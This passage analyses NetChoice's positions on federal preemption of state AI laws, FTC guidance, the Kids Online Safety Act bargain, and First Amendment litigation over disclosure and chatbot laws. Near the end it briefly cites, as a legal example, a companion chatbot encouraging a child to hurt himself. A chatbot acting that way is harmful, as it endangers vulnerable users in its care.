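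On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. NetChoice called the draft "a great start" and praised it for punishing people who abuse AI rather than those who develop it. It also asked for changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that it said could expose trade secrets and private records.

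More than 130 groups, including unions and consumer advocates, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They warned that it would stop states from regulating AI. Law360 described a narrower effect, under which some state laws, such as those on the use of AI in hiring, might survive. Courts would have had to decide when a law "targets" development, and companies would have had an incentive to argue for a broad reading.

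Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, an approach lawyers call floor preemption.

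A federal floor would give NetChoice little of what it wants, because developers would still have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones. But common federal definitions might make the state laws more alike. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that Trahan had not released the full revised text. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will expire if it does not pass before January 2027, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of the House.

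### Why NetChoice told the FTC that guidance is not enough

In the executive order, Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices, in Section 5, preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a company misleads its customers if it alters true answers, so a state that requires such changes is requiring something federal law forbids.

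NetChoice supports the aim but argued in its comments of July 31, 2026 that the commission's draft policy statement would not achieve it. The statement lacks the force of law, and Section 5 has no express preemption provision. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. NetChoice added that even the Justice Department had avoided preemption arguments in its challenge to Colorado's law and relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments.

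A company that followed the commission's guidance might have no defense against a state lawsuit, while one that followed state law might face a federal investigation. NetChoice therefore asked for a safe harbor from Section 5 liability for companies that comply with state law in good faith and tell users about it. It wanted another for safety measures, because a chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack is not deceiving anyone. It also warned that the First Amendment limits the commission's power over AI outputs as it does the states'.

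These are strong arguments, and NetChoice made them against a plan from an administration it supports. It proposed instead a report to Congress under Section 6(f) of the FTC Act that would identify conflicting state requirements, document what they cost developers and recommend a federal standard with an express preemption clause. A careful report would also test the patchwork argument far better than counting bills does.

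### The Kids Online Safety Act bargain

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal to support other technology bills in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, led the talks. Her office said the package would include the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which covers digital replicas of people), and age verification requirements.

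NetChoice wants federal preemption of state AI laws but has long opposed the children's online safety rules that would be traded for it. NetChoice's *The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) Is Likely Unconstitutional* calls the 2025 version of the act "censorship legislation." The Senate version would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scroll. Age verification is also close to the identification mandates that Hedger warned about in March.

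Critics suspected that the industry was behind the bargain. In a letter that Tech Oversight (2026) published in March, parents, young people and campaign groups quoted Bos as telling Roll Call about discussions of "leveraging, or using, possibly, a kid's package" to pass AI preemption. Her words show that NetChoice knew about the idea, but not that NetChoice proposed it or would have accepted the Senate's version of the act in return.

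The House then passed a different children's package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. The bill had no duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), and left out preemption of state AI laws, according to POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. NetChoice opposed it, saying it interfered with free speech and failed to "meaningfully preempt" state rules for online platforms. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

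The bargain divided supporters of preemption. Loesel (2026) described it in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* as trading free expression online for free markets. His employer, the James Madison Institute, had signed the January letter alongside NetChoice. Snap, X and OpenAI, which are NetChoice members, might find the terms easier to accept because they have endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act. NetChoice could also let the package pass and then challenge the children's provisions in court, hoping to keep the preemption. This strategy is speculative, but Congress could guard against it by specifying that if a court strikes down either part, the other is void too.

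### AI company leaders who want binding rules

Some leaders of AI companies now want more federal regulation than NetChoice does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing. Anthropic is not a known NetChoice member, so his proposal is not evidence of a split inside the group.

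NetChoice's most relevant statements came before that proposal. In October 2025 comments to the White House science office, NetChoice (2025) rejected "heavy-handed, top-down mandates" as a way to win the AI race. Its response to the June draft was milder. It welcomed a bill that would have put binding duties on large developers, and objected to the audits and data sharing but not to federal safety rules in general.

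Outside checks are therefore the main point of disagreement. NetChoice's worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an auditor may need to see details of a model that competitors would pay a great deal for. But financial auditors have a duty to keep the records they see confidential, and a federal law could impose a similar duty on AI auditors. Without outside checks, the government and the public would have to rely on developers' own accounts of whether their models are safe.

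## The First Amendment lawsuits and what they mean for AI laws

Most of NetChoice's lawsuits concern social media, but AI companies now rely on some of the same precedents.

### How the lawsuits work

NetChoice raises constitutional objections while a bill is still pending. In Tennessee, Bos told senators that part of the safety plan was compelled speech, meaning speech the government requires a person or company to make. If the state enacts a law anyway, NetChoice typically sues the attorney general before the law takes effect and asks for a preliminary injunction. Courthouse News reported that in one suit against California, NetChoice sought a declaration that the law was unlawful and an injunction protecting its member companies.

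To get a preliminary injunction, NetChoice has to persuade the judge that it will probably win the case and that its members would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The judge rules before trial, so an early victory can keep a law out of force for years.

NetChoice then cites the victory in lawsuits against other states. In a complaint against California, NetChoice (2024) said that judges across the country had blocked similar laws, and listed Utah's first. In its complaint against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) cited an earlier ruling on warning labels and asked the court to block "this law too." Lawyers routinely cite favorable rulings, but a preliminary injunction reflects only a judge's prediction of who will win, and it does not bind other district judges. The injunction is even weaker evidence about an AI bill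 that has little in common with the blocked law.

### No lawsuit against an AI law so far

NetChoice does not appear to have sued over any law aimed at AI itself. In November 2026, the website that carried Foster's announcement of the New York suit listed 27 NetChoice cases. Judging by their titles, none concerns an AI law.

The group has filed briefs supporting a challenge to one deepfake law, California's AB 2655, which required certain websites to remove or label "materially deceptive" election content within 72 hours. The challengers were The Babylon Bee, a satirical site, and X, a NetChoice member. NetChoice (2025) supported them in the district court, and NetChoice (2026) did so again when California appealed. In the appeal brief, the group argued mainly that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 because the state would be holding websites liable for what their users post, an argument the district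 court had already accepted. That argument would help little against a frontier safety law, since the developer, not a user, writes the safety plan.

### The precedents that matter for AI

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the best known of these lawsuits, NetChoice and CCIA challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

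Yet the court did not strike down either law. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which are lawsuits to strike down a law in all or most of its applications. The lower courts had focused on the main feeds of services like Facebook and not examined how the laws applied to, say, direct messages. The justices sent both cases back so the lower courts could weigh the laws' unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones.

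An AI developer can argue from *Moody* that training a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular way is also an editorial choice. But the majority left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that only follow users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI tool.

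*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2024, is closer to the frontier bills. California had required online services to report on how their products might harm children and how they would reduce the danger. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the court kept that requirement blocked. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the requirement was a problem because businesses had to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. It raised the same problem for every company, so the facial challenge succeeded despite *Moody*.

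The court did, however, lift the injunction against the rest of the law because the lower court had applied the wrong tests, as EFF, a digital rights group, noted. NetChoice won another injunction in 2025, and California's appeal reached a Ninth Circuit panel in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

X won a similar case on its own in 2024. California wanted platforms to report on how they handled categories of content that the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation, and the Ninth Circuit blocked those reports. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* points out that a separate duty to publish terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed over it. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that the judges suggested a state could require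 companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. That suggestion helps a state defend an AI law, because many frontier developers already have safety policies.

### Warning labels

In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to show minors warnings about social media's effects. The state appealed to the Tenth Circuit that December. On April 29, 2026, NetChoice sued Minnesota over a mental health label law. It argued that the state can warn residents itself in many ways but cannot make platforms deliver the warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit* (2026). NetChoice is also challenging California's label law, and its New York suit followed in November.

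These cases could affect chatbot laws, some of which require notices. New York requires companies to remind users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a human, according to FIRE, a free speech group. That reminder should be easier to defend than a social media label, because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine, while researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A safety plan differs from both because the developer writes it in its own words.

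### Where NetChoice has lost

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) relied partly on standing, the right to bring a case. An association can sue for its members only if the court can decide the claim without each member taking part. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and algorithms differ from company to company. Crowell & Moring warned in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) that the decision could make such suits difficult for technology trade groups. NetChoice won on one provision, a restriction on showing "like" counts, as the *Harvard Law Review* noted in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

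Large technology companies later sued over the feed law themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. NetChoice could face the same difficulty if it claimed an AI law interfered with how its members' models respond to users. Google and OpenAI might have to take part and explain in court how they train their models. A requirement to publish a safety plan would be easier for NetChoice to challenge alone, because it raises much the same question for every developer.

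The Sixth Circuit ruled against NetChoice in 2026 over an Ohio law requiring parental consent for children's social media accounts. That court also covers Tennessee, so NetChoice's warnings of a lawsuit there may now be less persuasive. NetChoice's case against a Florida social media law is going to trial, and NetChoice will need evidence as well as legal argument. NetChoice and CCIA had argued in May that the law was unconstitutional both on its face and as applied to members' sites that curate users' posts, according to MLex's *NetChoice, CCIA say Florida social media law is facially unconstitutional* (2026).

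Even a strong constitutional argument may not be enough to block a law while a court considers it. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law while NetChoice's lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. Bluesky and Nextdoor then announced that they would block users in Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Their decisions give some support to NetChoice's warning that companies may leave a state because of its laws, though they were responding to age checks, not AI rules.

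### Three tests for compelled disclosure

A court reviewing a disclosure law chooses among three tests, and the choice often decides the case. Two of them, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*, are named after Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
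| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer*. Judges disagree about when each test applies. Commercial speech plainly includes advertising, but it is less clear what else it includes. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe as a minority view.

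### Applying the tests to a catastrophic risk plan

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risk. The closest precedent for such a requirement is a ruling on climate disclosures. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided a challenge to two California laws brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several state business groups (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

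The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated these figures as commercial speech because they were facts about the company that mattered to investors. But the court held that requiring reports on climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that those reports called for predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

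A developer would argue that its safety plan resembles the climate risk report. To set a threshold for catastrophic risk, the developer has to imagine disasters that have never happened and judge how much danger is acceptable, using the state's definition of a catastrophe. The plan also has little to do with a sale, because few people compare developers' plans for preventing a pandemic when they choose a chatbot.

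The state would say the plan is more like the emissions figures, because it describes what the developer does with its own product. Under SB 53, a developer that considers the risk tiny can say so in its plan. Investors and business customers also have good reason to care about the plan, since a disaster could ruin the developer.

If the developer won this argument, the court would apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, but the developer could point to alternatives that restrict speech less, such as collecting the plans in confidence or regulating dangerous practices directly. The judges in the climate case similarly mentioned voluntary disclosure and direct limits on emissions. The state's best reply is that outside experts may find flaws that officials miss, and that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed safety rules, but the state would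 probably still lose. NetChoice might not like direct regulation either, since it also opposed SB 1047, which regulated safety practices more directly.

Under *Central Hudson*, the argument would shift to whether publishing plans reduces the risk. For emissions, the court relied on studies that found they fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. No state can produce a comparable figure for catastrophes that have not occurred. A state could instead argue that developers are more likely to follow a plan when journalists and former staff can compare it with the developers' conduct. It could also note that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. The state would have a reasonable chance, but it would need evidence to support these arguments.

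*Zauderer* would be the easiest test for the state to pass. A developer's procedures are facts, and describing them costs little compared with training a frontier model. The developer would answer that the subject is controversial because experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk. Courts have rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risks. But those warnings required sellers to express the state's view of a product, while a developer can state its own view in a safety plan.

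A court might reasonably uphold the parts of a plan that describe existing tests and security measures, which look fairly safe, but block a duty to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. NetChoice's objection to the risk thresholds in the Tennessee bill was therefore serious, though it would not have justified rejecting the whole bill. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by following Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask companies for facts instead of judgments. The climate ruling is preliminary, and it binds federal district courts in California but not in New York or Tennessee.

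### xAI's lawsuits against California and Colorado

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, brought the first major test of an AI disclosure law when it sued California on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data that cover details such as its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that quoted the order, he concluded that the law probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help people compare AI models and so relate to an actual or potential purchase. He applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* because xAI's case was too far removed from misleading advertising. He found it too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, but said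 xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its May brief it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company wants strict scrutiny, and California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told Transformer that California would probably win. His group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), filed a brief for the state in July with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed another, described in Knight Institute's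 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice does not appear to have filed one on either side.

The appeal was still pending in July, with AB 2013 in force. The November climate ruling probably helps California, because a summary of training data consists mostly of facts about the developer's own product. But the ruling does not settle whether *Zauderer* applies, since the judges upheld the emissions reports under the stricter test without deciding that question.

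In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over its high-risk AI law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that xAI cited *Moody* to argue that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the state was forcing it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. This argument goes much further than the case against AB 2013. If every choice in building a model were protected expression, a state would struggle to regulate even a hiring tool that rejected qualified applicants because of their race.

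The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, but it made an equal protection claim. It alleged that Colorado's law both forced developers to discriminate and let them discriminate to promote diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The department's support therefore adds little to xAI's speech argument.

The court has not ruled on that argument either. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado, which expected legislators to replace or amend the law. Companies will not face penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts new rules or legislation to seek that injunction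 or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026). A draft replacement would repeal the original law and take effect on January 1, 2027, Rocky Mountain Voice reported in late April. xAI could then redirect its constitutional claims at the new law. Because the court paused enforcement without ruling that the law was unconstitutional, NetChoice cannot cite the pause as precedent against other states.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

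Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot tells its users. In May 2025 a federal judge let most claims proceed in a lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, but declined to rule on whether the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported opposing views of that decision. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology feared that, without First Amendment protection, governments could restrict chatbots' answers based on viewpoint. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center replied that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts.

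*Moody* has not ended this disagreement. Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that *Moody* and other recent Supreme Court decisions weaken the case for protecting chatbots, especially against child safety rules. FIRE takes the opposite view and compares chatbot bills with the social media laws that several states tried to pass. Both sides have a point. People use chatbots to learn and to discuss politics, so a ban on certain answers would restrict what they can read even if no person wrote the words. But a companion chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself is also a product with a dangerous defect, and courts have long let people sue over such defects.

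Challenges to disclosure laws don't depend on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, because a company writes its own safety plan and the First Amendment covers that plan either way. The question matters far more for restrictions on companion chatbots, such as California's vetoed AB 1064.
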